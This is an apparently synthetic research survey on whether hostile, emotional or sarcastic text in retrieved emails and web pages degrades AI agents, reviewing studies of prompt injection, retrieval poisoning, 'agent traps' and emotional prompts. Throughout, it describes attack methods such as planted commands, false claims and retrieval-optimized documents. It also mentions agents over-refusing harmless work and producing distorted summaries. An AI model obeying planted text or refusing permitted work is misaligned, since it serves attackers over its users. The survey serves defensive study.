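# Hostile and emotional text in retrieved content as an attack on AI agents

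## Agents, retrieved text and what counts as hostile

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a web browser. The user states a goal, and the agent works out which tools to call and in what order. Retrieved content is the material that enters the agent's working text from outside, such as web pages, emails, documents and the output of other programs, and much of it comes from strangers.

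Anyone who can publish a page or send an email can put text in front of an agent. Security researchers have mostly studied planted commands. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) note in *Voluntary Servitude* that the benchmarks for such attacks consist almost entirely of texts that contain one. But insults, threats, rage or despair might also make an agent less reliable, even when nothing in the text asks it to do anything. Hostile text here means text that insults, threatens, accuses or expresses rage, whether or not anyone planted it to do harm. Emotional text is the wider class, which also includes distressed, fearful, sad and sarcastic writing.

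### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model receives this prompt as tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and generates new tokens that either answer the user or request a tool call. If the model requests a call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message.

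Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to sort email from its suppliers. A buyer at the company asks it to go through the morning's messages, enter any changed delivery dates in the order system, mark whatever needs a person's attention and write a short summary. The model calls the inbox tool, and the software fetches a message and adds it to the text that already contains the buyer's request. The model generates its next action from all of that text. It might change a date in the order system, for example, and then open another message.

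The email stays in the agent's context after the agent has dealt with it. In Codex, every new prompt begins with the entire previous one, and Bolin says an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex condenses the history only when it grows past a set length. So a furious message from one supplier is still there when the agent turns to a polite message from another. A test that checks only how the agent handled the furious message could miss part of its effect.

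### Why a model has no wall between reading and obeying

Database software once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing commands into form fields. Programmers can now prevent this by having the database engine treat input only as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such fix. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between the buyer's request and the supplier's email. The post gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate.

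Codex labels each item in a prompt with a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with system instructions at the top and the user's words lower down. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to prioritize the most trusted instructions. Models learn this behavior in training, so it can fail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not as a hard boundary.

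Evidence also suggests that the labels affect the model's internal activity less than the style of the text does. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. It gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the labels were correct, and 83% when all labels were removed. But this experiment concerns text that sounds like a particular speaker, and it gives no direct reason to think that an angry supplier sounds like the buyer.

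Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, formalize the problem as classifying whether an internal representation came from trusted or untrusted text. If both sources are equally likely, even the best possible classifier errs with probability ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical representations and 1 when their representations never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the error is 5%. Single tokens are certain to overlap because a word like "should" maps to the same vector wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the deeper states that drive decisions also overlap. They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee separation, but this does not establish how often separation fails in practice. The result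 does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders or that have an outside program authorize tool calls.

One proposed property for models is that decisions to refuse, use a tool or write to memory should depend on what untrusted text means and not on irrelevant variation in how someone encoded it, such as swapped characters. Whether an insult counts as irrelevant variation depends on the task. A supplier's temper is irrelevant when an agent is entering a delivery date, but it may be the most useful information in the email when the agent is deciding which message a person should see first.

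Two kinds of attack are named after this lack of separation. For agents, prompt injection means planting a command in retrieved content so that the agent obeys it as if it came from its user. The command has to be meant for the agent. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) does not count a harmless request to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a meeting, even though it reads like an injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies planted commands by whether they are meant to add an action that nobody requested or only to alter the details or output of the agent's work, and by whether they call for a single act or a lasting rule in the agent's memory.

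Poisoning means adding false or manipulated documents to the sources from which a system retrieves. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write a retrieval system's answer as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where the model F combines the query q, the instructions P and the documents that the retriever R selects from the collection D. An attacker who can add to D can change one input to the answer without changing the others. The planted document may provide misleading evidence or carry a command, so poisoning and injection can overlap. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, instead reserves "data poisoning" for attacks on training data and lists the poisoning of a retrieval database as a technique of indirect prompt injection.

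### One email in four versions

Any text that an agent retrieves has a tone, makes claims and may contain a command. An attacker can vary these separately. In the table, the manufacturer's agent reads four versions of one supplier's email.

| Version | Tone | Claims | Command to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Polite | Delivery moves from 7 May to 14 May; the price stays the same | None |
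| Insulting | Abusive | The same | None |
| Accusing | Abusive | The same, plus a false charge that the buyer has left invoices unpaid | None |
| Commanding | Polite | The same as in the neutral email | Approve the supplier's latest invoice |

The case at issue is the insulting email, which contains the same facts as the neutral email and no additional requests. A reliable agent should therefore enter 14 May in the order system after reading either.

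The accusing email is a closely related case that has been studied much more. An agent that puts the supplier's account on hold after reading it may be responding to the accusation, and might have done the same if the supplier had made it politely. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) separates claims from commands with an example of two websites that sell airline tickets for £100. One adds an order to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The other adds a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. Only the first contains a command, but if the promise is a lie, the second can attract the agent's money just as well. Software that screens for commands would miss the promise, and a false promise is worded like a true one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar view from attacks on the company's own products, which increasingly resemble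 the tricks people play on each other. It argues that detecting such attacks becomes as hard as detecting a lie.

An instruction-free attack is planted text that changes an agent's behaviour without giving it a command. The term covers both the insulting email and the accusing email if somebody planted them, which causes confusion. Zendel and colleagues tested instruction-free attacks using fake customer reviews that made claims: a fabricated safety hazard, an invented endorsement and a comparison of services. If an attack of that kind succeeds, it is not evidence that abuse works.

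Real messages often fit more than one category in the table. Calling a buyer incompetent makes a claim of sorts. A threat makes a claim about the future and usually implies a demand. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who hears from one customer that a refund never arrived and from another that harm will follow if no refund comes. The second message is hostile in tone, makes a claim and is close to a command. Researchers who want to study tone have to choose insults that add as little new information as possible, which may remove some of the force of real hostility.

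### What it means for an agent to become less reliable

Task success is the simplest measure. The tester checks in the order system whether the agent entered 14 May against the right order. Many tasks have no single right answer. For those, the tester checks whether reading the abuse changes the agent's choice, such as which supplier it recommends for the next order.

An agent may also refuse by declining to process the message or abandoning the batch. Over-refusal is the error of declining a harmless request because something in the context looks dangerous. But an agent that passes a threatening email to a person may be doing what its owner wants, so testers need to decide beforehand which refusals count as failures.

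Hostile text can make an agent do unnecessary work even when the result is correct. The agent might reread the thread, check the order twice and draft an apology that nobody requested before entering the correct date. Testers can count the extra tool calls and tokens. Because the prompt grows at every step, the total data that Codex sends rises with the square of the conversation's length. Bolin explains that running the model takes more resources than sending the data, but caching keeps the growth in computation closer to linear. The last outcome is a distorted summary, from which the buyer learns that the supplier is angry but not that the delivery is late.

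Published studies tend to measure only one of these. Zendel and colleagues count how often the agent names the attacker's listing as its main or only recommendation. Schlichtkrull counts how often a model lets a planted document into a summary for the user. Both measures make sense for attacks meant to sell something, but an agent could score well on either and still get the delivery date wrong.

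Redirection makes an agent choose what the attacker wants, such as a particular product. Degradation makes it fail, refuse or choose worse, without steering it toward a particular outcome. NIST draws a comparable line between integrity violations and availability breakdowns. In an integrity violation, the system's output comes to serve the attacker's objective, for example through incorrect summaries or hijacked tasks. In an availability breakdown, users lose timely and consistent access to what the system does, for example because of unhelpful output or time-consuming background work. An agent that keeps working but chooses slightly worse, in no planned direction, fits neither category well. This is one of the likelier effects of an insult, since an insult doesn't name a product or point to an outcome. Abuse of a rival supplier might steer a choice, but it would then also make a claim about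 the rival.

Redirection and degradation also need different measures. For redirection, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. Degradation has no intended outcome to count, so researchers must compare the agent's performance with and without the hostile text. The result then depends on how they define the condition without it.

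### The matched control

Suppose the agent enters the right date after 95 of 100 neutral emails and after 88 of 100 insulting ones. The insults may not be the cause, because the insulting emails are also longer, put the date further down and contain words that are rare in business correspondence. A matched control is a comparison text with the same length, position and facts that differs only in the property under test. For the insulting email, it could be a polite email that replaces the insults with the same number of words of harmless chat about the warehouse.

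The precaution matters because models react to almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence and kept the gender the same, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The first result alone is therefore not good evidence of gender bias. They argue that every edit is a "compound treatment" because it changes both the property being studied and the incidental wording that expresses it.

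Yang and colleagues' remedy is to paraphrase the original text, changing about as many tokens as the edit being tested, and check whether the edit changes the output more than the paraphrase does. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. On a task of guessing occupations from short biographies, however, it confirmed a clear gender bias. They also warn against counting only changed answers, because a model whose confidence in an answer drops from 95% to 85% has reacted to the edit even though its answer is the same.

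Tone is harder to isolate than a patient's gender, because a writer cannot make an email angry by swapping a few words. *RATE* (2024) presents a method for estimating what drives the scores that AI systems give to text. It addresses the problem that a model asked to change a text's sentiment may also change its grammar and other features. One check is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment. If the scores don't return to their original values, the rewriting has changed something else. A researcher could make the supplier's neutral email angry, then neutral again, and see whether the agent handles the twice-rewritten version as well as the original.

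How strictly a test should control for other features of the text depends partly on who will use the result. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes the effect of one attribute alone from its natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Anger tends to come with capital letters, short sentences and urgency. An attacker doesn't need to know which of these affects the agent, but someone building a filter does, because removing swear words won't help if the capitals caused the problem.

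Zendel and colleagues kept the page slot, number and position of their planted reviews the same and varied what the reviews alleged. A fabricated hazard changed the agent's choice, but an accusation of ethical misconduct was no more effective than a review that only praised the attacker's listing. Without that comparison, a reader might have concluded that any damaging accusation would work.

The same design can separate tone from claim if the supplier sends a fifth email that makes the false accusation about unpaid invoices politely. Tone and accusation then vary independently, so the researcher can estimate the effect of each. A study that compares only the original accusing email with the neutral one changes both at once, and more runs will not show which of them the agent responded to.

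## The case for and against hostile text as a weapon

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives the most detailed account of wording as an attack on agents. It defines a trap as content built into a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent, and it sorts traps into six classes by the part of the agent's operation they target.

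| Class | Target | Example | Evidence the paper cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands hidden in a page's code | Direct tests; in one, hidden commands altered 15–29% of summaries |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Emotional or authoritative wording | Experiments on related effects, and analogy with human bias |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False documents in a knowledge base | Direct tests |
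| Behavioural control | Action | Commands to send out private data | Direct tests; in one, success rates above 80% across five agents |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A false report that makes many trading agents sell at once | Mostly theory and past market crashes, with some early experiments |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | Output that wears down a reviewer | An incident report; largely unexplored |

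Hostile text belongs under semantic manipulation, the class of attacks that work without overt commands. Franklin and colleagues describe three forms. An attacker can disguise a harmful request as something legitimate, such as a training exercise, to get it past the agent's safety checks. An attacker can also spread a story about a model's personality, in the hope that the model later finds the story in a search and adopts that personality. Franklin and colleagues call this persona hyperstition. In the third form, biased phrasing, the attacker fills a page with emotional or authoritative language. A model bases its summary on the source text, so loaded source text should make a loaded summary more likely.

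Their example of biased phrasing is a seller who describes a product as "the industry-standard solution". The phrase sets a tone, but it also makes a claim about the market that an agent could believe.

### What the evidence for semantic manipulation consists of

The argument for biased phrasing starts from the framing effect, in which people judge the same information differently depending on how it is presented. Franklin and colleagues cite research showing similar biases in language models. In one experiment, models answered logically equivalent maths problems differently depending on whether the wording used "more", "less" or "equal". In another, models evaluated the same text differently when researchers changed only the author's name. A third found that models use information less well when it is in the middle of a long text. These experiments show that models react to presentation,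 but none concerns emotion.

Two other experiments come closer. In one, shopping agents that first read traumatic stories chose less nutritious groceries, with large effects across models and budgets. However, the agents read the stories before they received the shopping task rather than on a page midway through it. In the other, models that retold a story were more likely to keep its negative and threatening parts than the rest. An agent with the same tendency might tell the buyer that a supplier is furious and leave out the new delivery date.

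None of the experiments cited for biased phrasing plants hostile wording in a page that an agent retrieves during a task, so extending their results to that case rests on analogy. Franklin made a stronger claim on X, writing that "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. The paper calls one of its systemic traps more hypothetical than real for now, and says that many categories still lack standard benchmarks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark that draws on the taxonomy, doesn't test emotional wording either, because its only example of semantic manipulation is persona hyperstition.

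Other threat models could cover hostile text, though they don't mention it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) separates altering what an agent observes from injecting instructions, and lists availability and goal integrity as different security properties. An insult that slows an agent down would alter its observations and reduce its availability. *AgentLSD* (2026) tests computer security agents by planting traps in their tasks, some of which contain fabricated evidence but no commands. One expected failure is that the agent keeps investigating without getting closer to the solution. Such a trap would degrade the agent's performance without giving it an instruction, but through false leads rather than tone.

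### Who would plant it, and for what

Most attackers can write only where a site lets its users enter text. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) therefore concentrates on planted text, and gives the example of an attack in the location field of a calendar event. Attackers can also plant text in reviews, comments and support tickets, or send an email to any address they have. A site's owner has far more control, and can detect visiting agents and show them a different page from the one people see.

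Attackers generally know little about the system they are attacking. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can add a single document but cannot see the rest of the collection and has no access to the model's inner workings. Someone who sends abuse to a company's inbox probably knows less, and may not know whether an agent reads the mail. Attackers may also be unable to tell whether an attack worked. A seller who plants a false review can watch sales, but a stranger who wants an agent to enter wrong dates never sees the order system, so cannot learn which insults work.

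Franklin and colleagues list commercial motives (hidden product endorsements), criminal ones (stealing data) and political ones (spreading misinformation). All of these require redirecting the agent. A scan of the public web that Google published in April 2026 suggests that people who plant text on real websites have a wider range of aims. It found commands meant to promote a business over its rivals, steal data or delete files, along with many pranks. Some site owners only wanted AI agents to leave. One planted a command directing agents to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources.

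An owner like that doesn't need to redirect the agent, because an agent that gives up, refuses or runs out of time has done what the owner wanted. A harasser may also be satisfied with any damage. For a commercial rival, the value of degrading an agent's performance depends on how many firms sell the product. If there are only two, damaging an agent's assessment of one sends the sale to the other. If there are ten, a confused agent might choose any of the remaining nine, so the rival would do better to steer the agent towards its own product.

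### Why tone might matter

The main theoretical argument, made in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), starts from the fact that a model first learns to predict text written mostly by people. Angry customers write differently from satisfied ones, and characters who feel guilty make different choices from those who feel vindicated, so a model that predicts such text well must have learned something about how emotion changes behaviour. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, but they cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with human patterns of behaviour. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the tone of users' requests.

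If this is right, an agent that has just read abuse might act somewhat like a person would. It might placate the sender, hurry, or check the same order three times. Anthropic also found that one of its Claude models has internal representations of emotion concepts that influence its behavior.

Some models are easily provoked into distressed language. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested models under pressure over several turns, for example by repeatedly rejecting their answers to an unsolvable puzzle. Over 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, contained strong negative emotion, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The pressure came from the user, whose words a model has reason to take seriously, and distressed language does not necessarily mean a wrong answer. But the gap suggests that a result from one model may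 not hold for another.

Agents also respond strongly to short text that doesn't ask them to do anything. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. They inserted one of ten lines under a product's title, such as a claim that the product was a best seller or that a newer version existed. When the two products had the same price and rating, the lines shifted the choices of 14 models by roughly 10 to 60 percentage points. These results show that an attack doesn't need a command, but they are weaker evidence about tone, because nearly every line also contains information about the product.

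An insult appeals to an attacker because it contains no commands for a filter to detect. A filter that removed angry messages would also remove genuine complaints, which a business usually wants to read.

### Why it might not

Developers train assistants to stay composed, and Anthropic found that post-training made high-intensity emotion representations, such as "exasperated", less active in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also found that emotion representations mostly reflect what the model is currently reading or writing and do not track a lasting mood. If so, a furious email might affect how an agent handles that email but have little effect on how it handles the next one. A model also has to represent the sender's anger to understand the message, but it can do that without acting angrily.

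Earlier evidence on retrieved text supports the same conclusion. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) collected web pages on both sides of 238 contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is safe. It gave each model one paragraph from each side and recorded which side the model's answer took. Every model except GPT-4 sided more often with paragraphs that closely matched the question, while positive or negative sentiment had only a small effect. Style changes, such as more technical language, made a paragraph no more convincing than adding a harmless closing line did, and sometimes less. The models are several generations old and the paragraphs were not abusive, but if sentiment strongly affected what models conclude, the results should have shown some sign of it.

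The other objection is that an attacker has better options than hostile text. In Chang and colleagues' tests, one planted email made an agent system built on GPT-4o hand over login keys in more than 80% of trials. The most effective of Cherep and colleagues' ten lines stated that a well-known review site had named the product its top pick. False promises, like the refund in Schlichtkrull's example, get past command filters as easily as insults do. Someone who can plant an insult can nearly always add a lie to it, so even a hostile attacker has little reason to rely on tone alone.

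That objection applies only when somebody is choosing a weapon. Franklin and colleagues distinguish active traps from passive adversarial examples, which are content that agents misunderstand because of their own limitations. Ordinary online abuse would be a passive case. A supplier who writes an angry email about an unpaid invoice isn't choosing a weapon, and he may not know that an agent will read it. Even if anger would make a poor weapon, the business that runs the agent has a reliability problem if his anger causes errors.

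### The attacker's arithmetic

Planted text has to reach the agent before it can do anything. The chance that it changes an outcome is therefore a product of two factors:

P(outcome changes) = P(agent retrieves the text) × P(text changes the outcome, once read)

Chang and colleagues measured the first factor on 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They added one malicious document for each query and checked whether it ranked among the top five results. The document never did on its own, but on most collections it almost always did once they added a short text optimized for retrieval. Preparing that text cost as little as $0.21 per query. It often worked less well on retrieval systems other than the one it was optimized for.

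The zero for unprepared text probably understates the danger from hostile text. The malicious document in those tests was a generic command unrelated to the query, whereas an angry review of a kettle would be relevant to a query about that kettle. If an agent reads every message in an inbox, the first factor is close to 1, and the sender needs no skill to get a message read.

The second factor has to be measured against a matched control. If an agent makes errors on 5% of neutral emails and on 8% of otherwise identical insulting ones, tone accounts for a net 3%. The table applies that figure to 10,000 tasks in which an agent compares products. **All the numbers in it are invented.**

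| Planted text | Chance of retrieval | Chance of changing the outcome, once read | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults on an ordinary page | 2% | 3% | 6 |
| False safety claim on an ordinary page | 2% | 30% | 60 |
| Insults on a page optimized for retrieval | 90% | 3% | 270 |
| False safety claim on a page optimized for retrieval | 90% | 30% | 2,700 |
| Insults in an inbox the agent reads in full | 100% | 3% | 300 |

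Better retrieval makes both the insults and the false claim 45 times as effective, so the false claim remains ten times as effective as the insults. A filter could change the ranking of the attacks. If a planted command works 40% of the time once an agent reads it, and a filter removes 95% of such commands first, the command would change 200 outcomes in the inbox, fewer than the insults would. The false claim would pass through the same filter and change 3,000. On these numbers, insults become the best choice only if the defender also checks claims, or if the attacker cannot risk a lie that somebody might trace.

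The second factor also varies with the decision. In Cherep and colleagues' experiment, the inserted lines shifted GPT-5's choices by 13 percentage points when the products differed in price and rating, and by 53 points when both were equal. Planted wording may therefore have the most effect when the options are nearly tied. It is more likely to sway an agent's recommendation between two similar suppliers than its report of a clearly stated delivery date.

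Even without an attacker, hostile text can cause errors if an agent reads enough of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's agent handles 2,000 emails a day and 1% of them are abusive. At the same 3% rate, the abuse would cause about three additional errors in a five-day week. No one would profit from them, and the company might never trace them to the tone of the emails.

### Where the predictions differ

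If tone matters, an agent should make more errors after an insulting email than after its matched control, and the difference should be larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. If tone doesn't matter, the difference should disappear once the control is matched closely enough. Similarly, a rude false accusation should do more damage than a polite one if tone matters, and the same damage if it doesn't.

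The argument from human writing also implies that models that lose composure under pressure, as Gemma 27B did, should be easier to disrupt than those that stay calm. The resulting mistakes should resemble human reactions to abuse, such as needless apologies or abandoned work. Scattered errors would be weak support for the argument, because any odd text can cause them.

Measuring errors on the polite emails that follow an abusive one is a sharper test, because the abusive text stays in the agent's context after the agent has moved on. Errors should also rise on those later emails if abuse puts the model into something like a lasting state, but not if the model's emotion representations reflect only the passage at hand.

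*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* found that stronger emotion in users' prompts produced only modest additional change. If retrieved text works the same way, an attacker would gain little by making it enraged rather than merely rude, and ordinary rude text would be nearly as disruptive as a deliberate attack.

The two cases also imply different behaviour from attackers. If abuse reliably drives agents away, site owners who want to keep agents out have a reason to plant it, so it should start to appear on their pages. Google's scan could not have detected such text, because it searched for phrases typical of commands.

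## Tests that change a text's tone and keep its facts

The studies that come closest to isolating the effect of tone test models that answer a single question without tools. Some add an emotional sentence and leave the question unchanged. Others rewrite a source in a different style and try to preserve its facts. Both changes usually shift accuracy by two points or less, and rewording the question often shifts it more.

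### Encouragement in the user's prompt

Research on emotional prompts began as an attempt to make models perform better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, wrote 11 short phrases, such as a remark that the task mattered to the user's career, and added them to the end of prompts. They called the method EmotionPrompt and tried it with six models on 45 tasks from two collections, Instruction Induction and BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on the first and 115% on the second. The average scores across the six models look much less impressive. (On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert.)

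| Tasks | No phrase | Average of the 11 phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, no worked examples | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, criticized Li and colleagues for basing their headline claims on the best phrase. Li and colleagues had picked that phrase by its scores on the same tasks they used to report the gain, which produces an apparent improvement even if no phrase has any effect. If the 11 scores vary at random around the same value with a standard deviation of σ, the highest will be about 1.59σ above the average. With a standard deviation of two points, the "gain" would be 3.2 points, roughly the gap between the average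 and best phrases in the table's first row.

Vaugrante and colleagues calculated that the average phrase improved BIG-Bench scores by 4.42% in relative terms, which is less than half a point. Even with the best phrase, the average score was only 17% higher than with no phrase. Relative gains are especially misleading when the starting score is close to zero. Llama 2's score rose from 0.06 to 2.05 with the best phrase, a 34-fold increase that left it barely better than guessing. For GPT-4, the average phrase lowered accuracy on Instruction Induction without examples, from 80.75% to 78.96%.

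Vaugrante and colleagues also tried to replicate the effect with six newer models on 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand, choosing a phrase at random for each question. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not statistically significant. But their test could easily have missed a modest effect in a single model. Each benchmark had only 150 questions, so even an 8.7-point gain for Llama 3-8B on one benchmark was not significant. They also found no overall benefit from asking models to think step by step, although the original studies had reported average gains of more than 35%.

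EmotionPrompt doesn't isolate tone, because some of its phrases are instructions to recheck the answer. *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (2023) later paired the method with "EmotionAttack", which uses emotional text to make models perform worse. The most effective phrase differed from task to task, and one that worked best on Instruction Induction did poorly on a harder set of reasoning problems. An attacker who found a damaging phrase on one task would therefore have little assurance that it would work on another.

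### Six emotions before the same question

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* describes a much cleaner test. For each question, GPT-4o wrote six sentences of five to eight words, one each for happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. Each sentence conveyed how the user felt about the assistant solving the problem. It could be rude or mildly insulting but could not change the question's facts, numbers or difficulty. One angry sentence was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

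The researchers put these sentences in front of questions from six benchmarks:

- GSM8K, which contains school maths problems
- MedQA, which contains medical exam questions
- BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages
- OpenBookQA, which tests common-sense knowledge
- SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations
- BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks

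The tests covered Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, with the randomness in the models' answers turned off. In most combinations of model, benchmark and emotion, adding the emotional sentence changed accuracy little. Accuracy in maths and medicine was particularly stable. OpenBookQA scores tended to fall slightly, and BIG-Bench Hard scores occasionally dropped for particular emotions. Scores varied most on SocialIQA, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

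For the maths problems, the researchers added a fourth model, GPT-OSS, and moved the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the question. In another version, they paraphrased the question itself. The table gives the results for anger as changes in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without emotion | Anger before the question | Anger in the middle | Anger after the question | Anger, question paraphrased |
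|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | −0.20 | −0.66 | −0.43 | −1.57 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | −1.80 | −1.27 | −0.89 | −2.48 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | −0.38 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −2.43 |
| Qwen3 | 93.93% | −0.15 | +0.23 | −0.45 | −1.66 |

The 1.80-point fall for GPT-OSS is the largest among the 72 combinations of model, emotion and position that kept the original question. Position made little difference. Paraphrasing lowered scores more than the anger did, and in the "surprise" version every model lost between 6.6 and 7.8 points. Falls that large may mean that some paraphrases made the problems harder or changed their meaning. They are also a reason to be wary of any study of tone that rewrites a whole text, because the rewriting may affect the results more than the tone does.

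The happy sentences are a rough control because they have the same length and position as the angry ones. Accuracy was lower with anger than with happiness in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and position, by an average of about half a point. So anger may have a small effect of its own on these problems. The evidence is weak because all 12 comparisons use the same questions, nobody planned the comparison in advance, and GPT-OSS accounts for half of the total difference.

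Two further tests used MedQA. In one, the researchers varied the intensity of a simple statement, from "I am angry" through "very angry" to "extremely angry", and did the same for the other five emotions. Accuracy fell slightly overall as the wording grew stronger, but not steadily, and some scores partly recovered at the highest level. In the other, four graduate students wrote emotional sentences, and Qwen3-14B scored about the same with these as with sentences written by GPT-4o. The comparison used 219 questions, too few to detect a difference of a point or two. The students' sentences were also rather mild. One expressed frustration at an ethical dilemma, while GPT-4o's version used the words "absolutely furious".

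#### Why social questions varied more

The user's mood doesn't change the answer to a maths problem. SocialIQA questions are about people in a described scene, for example how someone will feel afterwards or what they will do next. The researchers suggest that an emotional sentence interacts with the reasoning about intentions and feelings that these questions require. A model might treat "I feel like crying over this mess" as a clue about the people in the scene.

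There may also be a simpler reason. The models already answered about 95% of the maths problems correctly, so there were few where a stray sentence was likely to change the result. Social questions often have several plausible answers. Small changes in wording affected shopping agents most when the products were evenly matched, and they could also matter more when a question has several plausible answers.

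Whether an emotion helps or hurts also appears to depend on the question, and to be partly predictable. The researchers trained a small neural network, EmotionRL, to choose an emotion for each question. They ran every training question with all six emotions, trained the network to favour the ones that led to correct answers on similar questions, and tested it on new questions. Across five benchmarks, it matched or beat the average fixed emotion. Unlike the result for EmotionPrompt's best phrase, this one doesn't come from picking the best performer on the test questions. An attacker could in principle train a network to choose the most harmful emotion, but would need many questions with known answers and access to the target model or a similar one. EmotionRL's gains were modest, so the harm from such an attack might be too.

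The main limit on all these results is that the models encountered so little hostility. Each read one short sentence, in the user's voice, and then answered one question without tools. An abusive email can run to several paragraphs and remain in an agent's context for dozens of steps. The researchers say effects could be larger or different in longer conversations and open-ended writing.

### Sarcastic sources

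With a retrieved page, unlike a user's prompt, the model has to extract facts from the emotional text itself. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Emotional RAG LLMs* using Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. They retrieved passages for each question and had five language models rewrite them in 11 tones, including anger, condescension, fear and sarcasm. They measured the effect on answers only for sarcasm.

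Four models answered questions using several versions of the ten highest-ranked passages. In one version, every passage was sarcastic but kept its facts. In two others, some of the sarcastic passages also contained false facts. The researchers either placed these passages directly before correct ones or added them to the searchable collection and let the retriever select from it. The table gives each model's accuracy with the original passages and the change in percentage points for each of the other versions.

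| Model | Original passages | Sarcastic, facts kept | False sarcastic passages placed before correct ones | False sarcastic passages added to the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.6% | −0.2 | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.9% | −2.0 | −5.9 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 8B | 46.3% | 0.0 | −5.9 | −5.0 |
| Mistral Large | 46.4% | +0.6 | −2.5 | −2.0 |

When only the tone changed, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on average, and only Llama 2 70B lost more than a fraction of a point. When some facts changed too, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points when the false passages were placed by hand and 3.9 points when the retriever chose the passages. False statements would probably mislead models in any tone, so the last two columns alone don't show that sarcasm confuses them. Reichman and colleagues did not test the same false statements in neutral prose, so their results cannot show whether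 sarcasm made the statements more or less persuasive.

The order of the passages affected accuracy more than the sarcasm did. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 45.5% when the correct passage came before the false one, almost the same as with the original passages, and 41.4% when the false passage came first.

Changing the tone while keeping the facts is harder with sarcasm than with most styles, because a sarcastic sentence may literally state the opposite of what it means. The models still did well, which fits the finding in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* that stylistic changes do little to make a source more persuasive. But the models in both studies are old, and sarcasm about a topic is very different from abuse directed at the reader. Reichman and colleagues also asked for subtle sarcasm, and human raters gave the rewritten passages an average of only 3.2 out of 5, across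 all 11 tones, for how well they conveyed the intended tone.

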